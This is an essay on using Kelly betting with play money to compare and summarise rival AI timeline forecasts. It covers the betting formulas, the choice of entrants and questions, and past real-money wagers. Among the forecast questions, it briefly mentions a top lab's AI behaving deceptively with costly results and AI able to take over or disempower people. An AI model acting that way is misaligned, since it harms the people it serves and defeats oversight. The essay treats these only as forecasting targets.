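# Kelly betting between rival AI forecasts as a way to summarise disagreement about AI timelines

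## The problem of summarising disagreement about AI timelines, and the betting proposal

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect, and it may include some probability that this never happens. People who have read much the same evidence make very different forecasts. Anyone who wants to report what forecasters think has to summarise many of these distributions briefly, usually as a median year or a range of years. Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets, offers another way. The forecasts bet play money against each other on questions about AI progress, and the summary consists of those that have not lost nearly all their money.

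In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario AI 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) said they differed mainly on the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

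An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Erdil traced the gap to the software-only version of this loop, in which computing power stays fixed and the gains come from using it more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that such a loop would run for many orders of magnitude before petering out. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated during 2027, and expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot.

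The forecasts of 20% and fifty-odd per cent are hard to compare. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% for the next three years, a window that closes in late 2029, not at the end of 2028. Other forecasters answer different questions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be timing, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, and the death of everyone. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1-in-3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, assuming nobody slows development down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Comparing that forecast with Erdil's 20% makes little sense. A range computed from such figures would mix disagreement about the world with differences in the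 question.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Even when all forecasters answer the same question, the date can look vague because each one is unsure or because they disagree, and a single median shows neither the uncertainty nor the disagreement.

Even Kokotajlo, a leading figure of the short-timelines camp, has been very unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, reproduces an earlier distribution of Kokotajlo's for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policy maker who eventually understands the graph and replies, "you have no idea when it will happen". Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines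 Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that such systems will arrive before 2028.

The clearest numbers on disagreement come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though it is now out of date as a guide to opinion. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers about when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and the 55 years between those dates measure uncertainty. Experts also disagreed with each other, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, but the median expert's curve doesn't show this. When asked about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, experts gave answers that formed two big clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The median of such answers falls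 either in one cluster or in the sparse region between them, so reporting only the median leaves out at least one cluster.

Averaging two forecasts can hide how much they disagree. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030, while in another pair one gives 1% and the other 99%. The average is 50% for both pairs. But the first pair have nothing to bet about, whereas a serious bet between the second pair would nearly ruin one of them.

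### Why the spread of expert medians is not an error bar

The range of experts' medians is not an error bar around the true date, though it is easily mistaken for one. It resembles two kinds of statistical interval but does not meet the definition of either.

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage describes the procedure rather than any single interval, as a deliberately silly example in the paper shows. In the example, a procedure draws two observations from a population. If the first is larger, it gives an interval containing every number; if not, it gives an interval containing none. This captures the true mean exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure. But after the draw, nobody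 should give the interval a 50% chance of containing the mean, because they can already tell whether it does.

A credible interval, by contrast, describes someone's beliefs. A 95% credible interval is a range to which that person's probability distribution assigns 95% probability. Kokotajlo's earlier span from 2027 to after 2050 was an 80% credible interval. People habitually read confidence intervals as credible intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found this mistake even among people with long experience and a substantial education. Readers are therefore likely to treat a range labelled "experts" as a credible interval, even though it may not be one.

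The range of expert medians would be a confidence interval if each median were as likely to fall too early as too late and the experts erred independently. Five medians would then all land on the same side of the true date with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The range from the earliest to the latest would contain the true date 15 times in 16, making it a confidence interval of about 94%. But experts are not random draws around a true value. If all five take their date from one source, the range shrinks to a point and contains the true date only if the source was exactly right.

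AI forecasters share sources. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, after three months embedded at Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest influence on their new forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites it in explaining a change of forecast from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz describes many people re-evaluating their timelines in response to it. Treating these forecasters as independent would count the METR report several times.

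Forecasters can also all be wrong together. Less than three months before the METR report, the AI Futures Project published distributions from its forecasting model. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 at less than 4%. The team now infers a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's figures. METR's estimate is loose (its staff would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), so the miss may be smaller than it looks. Still, the differences between the team members' forecasts did not indicate that it was coming.

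The same thing has happened on a larger scale. A graph that Ord reproduces shows the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus falling from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years, which moved the predicted date about 40 years earlier. At least one of those two averages must therefore be wrong by 20 years or more, however closely the forecasters behind it agreed.

The range of medians is also not a credible interval, because it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. The expert with the earliest median puts half the probability before the range starts, and the expert with the latest median puts half after it ends. Each of them therefore gives the range at most a 50% probability, however many other experts have medians inside it. For example, Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030 and Ord's median of 2038, for a similar though not identical milestone, are eight years apart, but Ord's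 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

### The Kelly rule in one bet

A summary built on betting needs a rule for how much each forecast stakes. John Kelly worked one out at Bell Labs in the 1950s, though Bernoulli had it first, as MacKay notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). MacKay explains the rule with a biased coin. A bettor believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and can bet on heads at even odds, so a stake of 10 either wins 10 or loses 10. The bettor earns nothing by staking nothing, but goes bankrupt at the first tail by staking everything on every toss.

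If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and tails multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The Kelly rule picks the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm comes in because gains and losses compound, and logarithms turn a long product into a sum. With *p* for the believed probability of heads, the quantity to maximise is

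*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

and setting its derivative to zero gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. A bettor who believes 60% stakes 20% of wealth. The table follows 100 units of play money through 100 tosses of which 60 land heads, at different stakes.

| Share of wealth staked on each toss | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 450 |
| 20% (the Kelly stake) | 749 |
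| 40% | 78 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 100% | 0 |

All of this assumes that the bettor is right about the coin. If the coin is in fact fair, and the same bettor still believes 60% and stakes 20%, 13 of the 100 units remain after 50 heads and 50 tails. A bettor who believes 90% stakes 80% on every toss and has less than a hundredth of one unit left after only ten heads and ten tails. The betting proposal relies on the fact that bettors lose wealth when they act on false probabilities, and lose it very fast when they are overconfident.

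The coin calculation also applies to Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and therefore an 80% chance of "no", so at even odds the Kelly stake is 60% of wealth on "no". If we take Kokotajlo's "above 50%" as 60%, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth on "yes". If both have equal wealth, the two stakes do not match, and the odds have to shift until every bet has a taker. The price at which this happens is called the market price.

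### The proposal

The forecasters do not need to take part, because an organiser can calculate from each set of published probabilities what a Kelly bettor with those beliefs would stake. The competition then runs in three steps.

1. The organiser gives every rival forecast the same amount of play money. Each forecast that takes part is an entrant, and it may come from a person, a group, a computer model or a simple rule such as "the recent trend continues".
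2. The entrants bet against one another, by the Kelly rule, on questions that resolve, meaning questions with a date and a test that will settle the answer. As answers come in, money passes to the entrants that gave the higher probability to what happened.
3. The organiser reports every entrant that is still solvent, in the sense that its wealth remains above a level called the cut-off. These entrants form the surviving set.

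The result is a handful of complete distributions, disagreement included, in place of a single year.

Most of the method already exists. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, developed the theory of markets in which every trader follows the Kelly rule. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, has rival forecasting models bet against each other, treats each model's bankroll as a measure of its credibility, and gives examples from sport. Beuoy also cites Sethi and colleagues, who in 2025 used Kelly bets to evaluate models of the 2024 US elections, though at odds taken from the prediction market Polymarket. Nobody appears to have published results from such a competition on AI timelines.

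The nearest precedent is a one-off wager. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* includes an offer to bet with readers about when advanced AI will arrive. A commenter replied that such bets are hard to set up when one side sees a significant probability that civilisation ends if it wins. Play money removes the worry about collecting winnings, but wording the questions takes just as much work.

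One reason to prefer a contest to a simple count of correct predictions is that easy questions can inflate the count. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be judged against one another. For the same reason, winning a contest doesn't show that a forecaster is good. The play money stays within the competition, so someone ends up holding it even if every entrant forecasts badly.

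Any surviving set may not be a defensible summary of expert disagreement, because an eliminated entrant may hold a view that many experts share, and the survivors may be five versions of one view. Survival may also show only that a forecast fits the evidence so far, rather than that the forecaster is skilled. Erdil and Kokotajlo illustrate how slowly evidence can separate two people. If 60% again stands in for Kokotajlo's forecast, he gives an explosion before 2029 three times the probability that Erdil does, and Erdil gives no explosion by then twice the probability that Kokotajlo does. A factor of two or three would not bankrupt either of them, so the question on which they differ most publicly could not, on its own, remove either from the surviving set.

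## Choosing the entrants and the questions they bet on

One question rarely changes the ratio of two forecasts' bankrolls by more than a factor of two or three, so a competition needs many questions, and every entrant needs a probability for each. The organiser has to settle the entrants, their stakes and the questions before any answers are known, because someone who knows some of the answers can pick entrants or word questions to favour one forecast.

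### The entrants

Individuals are the obvious entrants, but a person may hold both a private view and a forecast that defers to other experts. One commenter under Ord's *Broad timelines* gives AI research maybe a 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter says these numbers lean towards a private view, to avoid starting a cascade of people deferring to each other. Private views make better entrants, because people who have already adjusted their forecasts towards one another's have little left to bet about. But a private view is not quite what the person would act on, so the organiser should ask everyone for the same kind of forecast.

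A group can enter with either the average or the median of its members' forecasts, and the choice matters more for betting than for a chart. Suppose three experts are each certain that a milestone will arrive in a different one of three periods. The average gives each period a probability of one third. The median uses the middle of the three experts' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each period, which is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. It therefore bets everything on the second period and goes bankrupt if the milestone arrives in either of the others. Adamczewski preferred the median for survey data because it is the same whether taken over probabilities or over years, but the average is safer in a betting competition. With equal stakes, the average is also the price the members would reach by betting individually.

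Published models can enter, and so can simple rules. The "no change" rule predicts that next year's figure will be close to this year's. The "trend continues" rule predicts that a quantity that has doubled every six months will quadruple over the coming year. Each rule needs a spread as well as a central guess, and its past errors can supply one. An expert who finishes behind the "trend continues" rule has not improved on extrapolating the trend for those questions.

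A scenario cannot enter the betting as written, because it is a single story. Taken literally, it puts 100% on its own dates, so it would lose its whole bankroll the first time an event came late. Even a good story is unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. The AI 2027 team never treated the scenario's dates as close to certain. In a comment on Ord's essay, a co-author explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that redating a near-final draft would have been a lot of work after he moved to 2028. Another commenter recalls that Eli Lifland, also on the team, had a median of 2031 at the time. "AI 2027" could therefore stand for two distributions with medians three years apart, and the organiser has to enter one or both of them instead of the story.

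### Starting wealth and near-copies

Each entrant's starting wealth acts as a prior, the trust its forecast gets before any evidence comes in. The opening market price is the wealth-weighted average of the entrants' probabilities, which is how someone unsure whom to believe would combine them. An entrant who starts with three times a rival's money is still ahead after evidence that favours the rival by a factor of two. A good track record might justify giving an entrant more money, but equal starting wealth is easier to defend because unequal amounts make the organiser's own opinion part of the result.

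Giving each entrant the same stake, however, puts more money behind views that several entrants share. Suppose Erdil gives an event a 20% probability and bets first against one entrant who gives it 60%, then against ten near-copies of that entrant. Everyone starts with 100 units. When a bet settles, each entrant's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the outcome's market price.

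| | One entrant at 60% | Ten entrants at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Market price of "yes" | 40% | 56% |
| Erdil's wealth after "yes" | 50 | 35 |
| Wealth of each 60% entrant after "yes" | 150 | 106 |
| Erdil's wealth after "no" | 133 | 183 |
| Wealth of each 60% entrant after "no" | 67 | 92 |

The copies pull the price most of the way to their own forecast. But in both columns, each copy has three times Erdil's wealth after "yes", and Erdil has twice each copy's wealth after "no". Everyone faces the same price, so it cancels when we take the ratio of two entrants' wealth. Near-copies therefore distort the market price and the absolute amounts of money, but they do not change the ratio between any two entrants. They also make up more of the surviving set.

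The organiser can prevent this by giving a family of related forecasts a single stake to share. If ten copies get 10 units each, the price returns to 40%. Deciding which forecasts are related is difficult. Forecasts from one team or one model clearly are. It is less clear for forecasts from people who moved their dates after reading the same METR report, since they may have interpreted it using quite different models of the world. A rule based on shared authorship or a shared model misses some dependence, but an organiser can apply it before knowing who will win.

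### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

Entrants can bet against each other only if they all have a probability for the same event. People can mistake one event for another even on a single website, as Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* shows. In 2022 the blog's author cited Metaculus on advanced AI. The researcher Matthew Barnett replied that Metaculus had no consensus position, and that the median on his own question there was later than 2100. The blog's author had meant a different question.

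Precise wording prevents such mix-ups, but may miss what people care about. In *Broad timelines*, Ord forecasts "transformative AI" and gives several examples of the threshold: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these milestones differ and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", and it is unclear how to tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed.

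Ord agreed, but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose, estimating how long people have left to influence the outcome. If the question is instead when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, someone still has to forecast how that date relates to when that time runs out. The answer also depends on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep only because a human must be legally responsible.

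Ord's vague threshold is probably the better target for planning a career, but a competition can't use it because its bets must eventually be settled. A carefully drafted precise question can come fairly close to a vague one, though. In August 2026 William MacAskill and two others bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies an official data series for settling the bet and measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, however official statistics later define it. If the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third official estimate.

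Some ideas are hard to turn into questions that forecasts can bet on. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus define a crash as revenue falling below set levels for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data centre business. A collapse in share prices would not count if revenue stayed above those levels, although most people would call it a crash.

### Which short-run questions bear on the long run

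A competition that reports within a few years can settle only short-run questions, so the organiser wants those whose answers matter most to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability a lot. A conditional tree is a chain of such events with a probability at each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions and put a shortlist to eight superforecasters and eleven experts, though each expert saw only part of it.

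They scored each question by its value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their probability of extinction. If the answer moves it from *p* to *p′*, the size of the move is

D = *p′* log(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *p′*) log((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of D over the answers "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. In Kelly betting, D is the expected growth in log wealth of a bettor who believes *p′* and can bet at a price of *p*. The researchers divided the value of information by its highest possible value, that of a question whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove.

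For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, free movement or their own money. The forecaster's probability of extinction would rise to 10% if the shutout happened and fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. The question of whether it will happen scores 25% of the maximum, and more than nine tenths of that score comes from the unlikely case where it does.

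The table gives the average scores for five questions that resolve by 2030, with the average probability each group gave to a "yes".

| Event by 2030 | Uncertainty removed: superforecasters | Uncertainty removed: experts | Probability: superforecasters | Probability: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, movement, money or similar | 3.55% | 1.26% | 16% | 37% |
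| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% | 33% | 17% |
| A panel judges extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% | 39% | 25% |
| A top lab's AI behaves deceptively, with costly results | 0.98% | 0.85% | 32% | 66% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own at scale | 0.02% | 0.98% | 35% | 54% |

The ranking is fragile because only four or five experts answered each of these questions, and no difference between two questions was statistically significant. Most of the top score of 3.55% comes from the superforecaster with the 25% score. A broader comparison is more persuasive. By the superforecasters' ratings, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative,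 but that result was not significant. An organiser who borrows popular questions will therefore probably get less informative ones.

Experts would learn little about the long run from even good short-run questions. On average, answering a 2030 question would remove 0.63% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for a later one. The experts' top question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an AI that is both general and aligned by 2070. The study concerned extinction, so finding questions about timelines would require repeating the exercise with an arrival date at the end of the tree. But if the same pattern holds for timelines, a competition that finishes by 2030 will leave much of the long-run disagreement unresolved.

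A competition also needs questions on which the entrants disagree, since no money moves between two forecasts that give the same probability. McCaslin and colleagues' second measure, the value of discrimination, captures how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. A rougher test is the ratio between the probabilities each side gave, and the deception question does well on it. Experts gave it 66% and superforecasters 32%, so whichever way it resolves, one group will have given the outcome about twice the probability the other did. Ten such questions could separate the groups by a factor of a thousand if one side were right every time, though less if the questions all depend on the same underlying event.

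### Bins and zeros

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, such as a revenue figure or the year a milestone arrives, the organiser divides the range into bins and entrants bet on which bin the outcome will fall in. Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's earlier distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The last bin has to include "never", or the probabilities won't add up to 100%.

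The choice of bin boundaries affects who gains. Suppose two entrants both give the milestone a 35% chance of arriving in the next presidential term. One spreads this evenly, at 8.75% a year, while the other puts 20% on 2030 alone. If the milestone arrives in 2030, four-year bins move no money between the two, but yearly bins put the second entrant ahead by a factor of 2.3. An organiser who drew the bins after the event could choose either result. The organiser has similar freedom when filling in the curve of a forecaster who has published only two or three points. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve made only a small difference to survey aggregates, but it could matter more for the probability that a single entrant gives to an unusually early date.

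Forecasts of 0% need a separate rule, because an entrant who gives 0% to something that then happens loses everything and cannot recover. Some people do give forecasts of 0% or 100%. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, at least a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 100%. In the comments under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Vasco Grilo recalls participants in a forecasting tournament who gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and suspects that some of them meant a very low number.

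A floor fixes this by raising every probability below, say, 1% to 1%. If the market price of an event is 40% and it happens, an entrant that said 0% keeps 2.5 units out of 100 instead of nothing, and can still recover. The floor reduces an entrant's wealth only slightly on each question, but the losses add up. If an entrant correctly says 0% on a hundred questions but has to bet as if it had said 1%, its wealth relative to a rival the floor never affects ends up at 37% of what it would otherwise have been. A 1% floor is also too high when there are many bins, since an entrant certain of one bin out of twenty would have to give up 19% to the others. The floor should therefore shrink as the number of bins grows, and it is worth asking entrants that say zero whether they mean it.

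### Why real money works badly

A wager from April 2022 had most of the drafting problems above, and others that come from betting money. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu bet that at most one of seven milestones would occur by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. Two people accepted. One put up $500 against $500 for 2026, and the other put up $1,500 against $500 for 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett's retrospective covers each milestone.

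| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Computing use was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would lose the bet |
| Above 90% on the MATH benchmark, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
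| Above 80% on the hardest coding problems in the APPS benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than people had claimed |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes at near-human speed | Still thought the bet was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was low |

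A "trend continues" entrant would have beaten them on the second milestone, since doubling every six months for 3.5 years multiplies computing use by 128. On most of the other milestones, Barnett blamed the questions more than the forecast. Barnett's median for AI that does very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, while the median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, which is still a long timeline. The surviving set of entrants can only be as good as the questions. In a competition on these seven milestones, Barnett's forecast would have lost heavily, mostly on questions that hardly tested the claim about 2047.

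One commenter also pointed out that the 2030 taker had to lock up funds for eight years to earn 33%, which is less than 4% a year and worse than the commenter expected from an index fund. The terms were open to dispute too. A would-be taker wanted the bet void if the major labs deliberately slowed down. When it later emerged that OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, the person who had proposed the clause couldn't say whether this counted as a slowdown.

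Grilo's January 2025 offer met much the same resistance. If a Metaculus question on superintelligence resolved by the end of 2028, Grilo would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation; otherwise the other side would pay Grilo the same amount. A commenter who expects superintelligence to go badly described the bet as winning $10,000 while dead or losing $10,000 while alive. Grilo answered that a later deadline could compensate. Someone with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after a win would still gain 8% of the stake on average, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08. Grilo accepted that no deadline would satisfy someone pessimistic enough about being paid. Another critic pointed out that the Metaculus question measured the gap between "weak AGI" and superintelligence, so an ambiguity about weak AGI could stop the question from resolving even if superintelligence arrived. Grilo replied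 that no money would change hands in that case.

The usual fix is to pay the pessimist first. The commenter suggested that Grilo pay $10,000 immediately and, if the world still existed in 2029, get it back with a further $10,000 × *x*. Ignoring interest, someone who gives doom a probability *p* breaks even when *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a person who puts it at 50% should accept any *x* up to 1. The commenter would not accept *x* = 1 and would start to consider the bet at around 0.5. Grilo had already made a bet with up-front payment, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Such a bet is effectively a loan, and it suits people who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. One participant in that discussion could only get loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

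Tamay Besiroglu proposed another way to avoid the long wait. After a fixed period, say five years, both sides report their current odds to an intermediary, and either may end the bet. The payout depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. To discourage false reports, each side must accept follow-up bets at the odds it has reported. This frees the money sooner, but it pays people for predicting where the two sides will end up agreeing, which may not be the truth.

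Grilo thought the most likely reason for the lack of takers was that people don't really believe in short timelines. The objections make that hard to conclude, because they gave sincere believers good reasons to refuse too. An accepted bet is nearly as hard to interpret. The person who took the 3:1 side against Barnett and Besiroglu must have put the chance of winning above 75% for the bet to make financial sense, but we can't tell from the stake whether their estimate was 76% or 99%. MacAskill staked $10,000 in the growth bet at a price of 20%. That stake would imply a belief of 30% for a Kelly bettor worth $80,000, and 20.8% for one worth $1 million.

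### What play money fixes and what it gives up

With play money, nobody's savings are tied up, and a unit is worth the same whether or not the world has been transformed. All entrants can start with the same amount, so a stake reflects only the forecast. Since the organiser places the bets, nobody can decline one, and the bets can use each entrant's whole distribution instead of one side of a threshold. People also seem more willing to state a probability. Two people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer in dollars, while traders in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money market on Manifold, at one point put Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning the 2026 bet at 8%.

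Forecasters can still dispute how a question resolves, so an arbiter has to be named before the questions open. The parties to the growth bet left theirs to be chosen later. The main drawback of play money is that it gives forecasters less incentive to be careful. Barnett bet on the MATH problems before downloading them and discovering how easy many of them were, and a forecaster with nothing at stake has even less reason to look first. People can also publish a startling number for attention if they can lose only play money. And when the organiser enters a forecast from a published curve, its author may never have read the question, so a loss may reflect the organiser's reading of the curve rather than the forecaster's judgement.

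## How wealth moves between forecasts

After the entrants have given their probabilities, the rest of the competition is arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out most of it for markets in which everyone follows the Kelly rule.

### What an entrant stakes

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while other people are still taking bets. If the wire is perfect, the gambler should stake everything, doubling the money with every even-odds bet. If the wire sometimes garbles a result, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but eventually leads to bankruptcy. Kelly's gambler therefore maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, because winnings and losses compound. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest the winnings should maximise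 expected winnings instead. Kelly's rule suits this competition because entrants carry their wealth from one question to the next.

The biased coin in the first section paid even odds. Other odds are easier to handle as contracts. A "yes" contract costs *m*, the market price, and pays 1 unit if the event happens. A "no" contract costs 1 − *m* and pays 1 unit if it doesn't. An entrant who spends a fraction *f* of its wealth on "yes" loses that fraction if the event fails to happen, and gains *f*(1 − *m*)/*m* if it happens. With *p* for the entrant's own probability, the quantity to maximise is

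*p* log(1 + *f*(1 − *m*)/*m*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

*f* = (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

An entrant whose probability is below the price buys "no" instead and stakes (*m* − *p*)/*m*. At a price of 50%, the formula for buying "yes" becomes 2*p* − 1, the rule for the coin. An entrant who agrees with the price stakes nothing.

The entrants from the previous section's bet, one at 60% and the other at 20%, this time have 50 units each. The price is again 40%. The first stakes a third of its wealth, 16.7 units, on "yes". The second stakes half, 25 units, on "no". Each stake buys 41.7 contracts, so every "yes" contract is matched by a "no" contract.

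Kelly also described the same bets in a way that simplifies the later steps. The entrant spends all its wealth, putting a fraction *p* into "yes" contracts and 1 − *p* into "no" contracts. The 60% entrant spends 30 units on 75 "yes" contracts and 20 units on 33.3 "no" contracts. One "yes" and one "no" together cost 1 unit and always pay 1 unit, so the 33.3 matching pairs are equivalent to holding cash. The remaining 41.7 "yes" contracts cost 16.7 units, the same as the stake above. In Kelly's words, "the gambler ignores the posted odds", because the split depends only on the gambler's own probabilities.

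This works only if nobody takes a cut. Bookmakers who want a guaranteed profit charge more than 1 unit for the pair. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024) show in *Online Learning in Betting Markets* that this margin opens a gap between the two prices, and that a Kelly bettor whose probability falls in the gap doesn't bet. An organiser using play money has no reason to charge a margin.

### The price at which the bets balance

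At a price of 50%, the first of the same two entrants would want 20 "yes" contracts and the second 60 "no" contracts, leaving 40 "no" contracts unmatched. The organiser needs to find the price at which the two numbers are equal.

Write *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the entrants' wealth shares and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for their probabilities. The first entrant spends *w*₁*p*₁ on "yes" contracts at a price of *m* and so holds *w*₁*p*₁/*m* of them. If the event happens, the "yes" contracts are all the money anyone has. The organiser neither adds nor removes money, so the payouts must add up to the original total, which is 1:

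(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …)/*m* = 1.

Therefore *m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, the average of the probabilities weighted by wealth share. In the example, *m* is half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%. When wealth is equal, *m* is the plain average, and *Condorcet Markets* (2023) notes that no other price balances the bets.

The derivation assumes that bettors take the price as given. A real bettor who held half the money in the market might bet less, because large bets move the price. Here the organiser places the bets, so bettors cannot make that adjustment.

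The result also depends on the betting rule. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, points out that the price can be far from bettors' average belief if they maximise expected wealth rather than its logarithm. Such bettors also stake everything they have whenever they disagree with the price, so one question would bankrupt everyone on the losing side.

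*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and we don't know which. When two people start from the same prior and have independent evidence, it is correct to multiply their odds, after allowing for the prior. If both started at 50% and their evidence took each of them to 80%, their combined evidence supports 94%. The market price would stay at 80%, because it is an average of their forecasts and can't go beyond the most extreme one. AI forecasters share a lot of evidence, so multiplying their odds would usually give too extreme a probability, but the price may still be too moderate when several of them have reached similar forecasts from different evidence.

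### Why settling a bet applies Bayes' rule

If the event happens, each "yes" contract pays 1 unit, which multiplies an entrant's wealth share *w* by *p*/*m*. If it doesn't happen, each "no" contract pays 1 unit, which multiplies *w* by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). The table shows these calculations for the example.

| | Entrant at 60% | Entrant at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 50% | 50% |
| Net bet, out of 100 units in total | 16.7 on "yes" | 25 on "no" |
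| Multiplier after "yes" | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 | 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 |
| Share after "yes" | 75% | 25% |
| Multiplier after "no" | 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 | 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 |
| Share after "no" | 33% | 67% |

A question with many bins works the same way, except that each bin has its own price.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same numbers. Suppose someone thinks that one of the two entrants has the right model of the world and gives each a 50% chance. If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the chance that the first entrant is right by the probability that entrant gave to the event, then divides by the overall probability of the event: 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 75%. Here 0.5 is the starting share, 0.6 is *p*, and 0.4 is the market price. An entrant's wealth share therefore behaves exactly like the probability that the entrant has the right model, so starting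 wealth acts as a prior.

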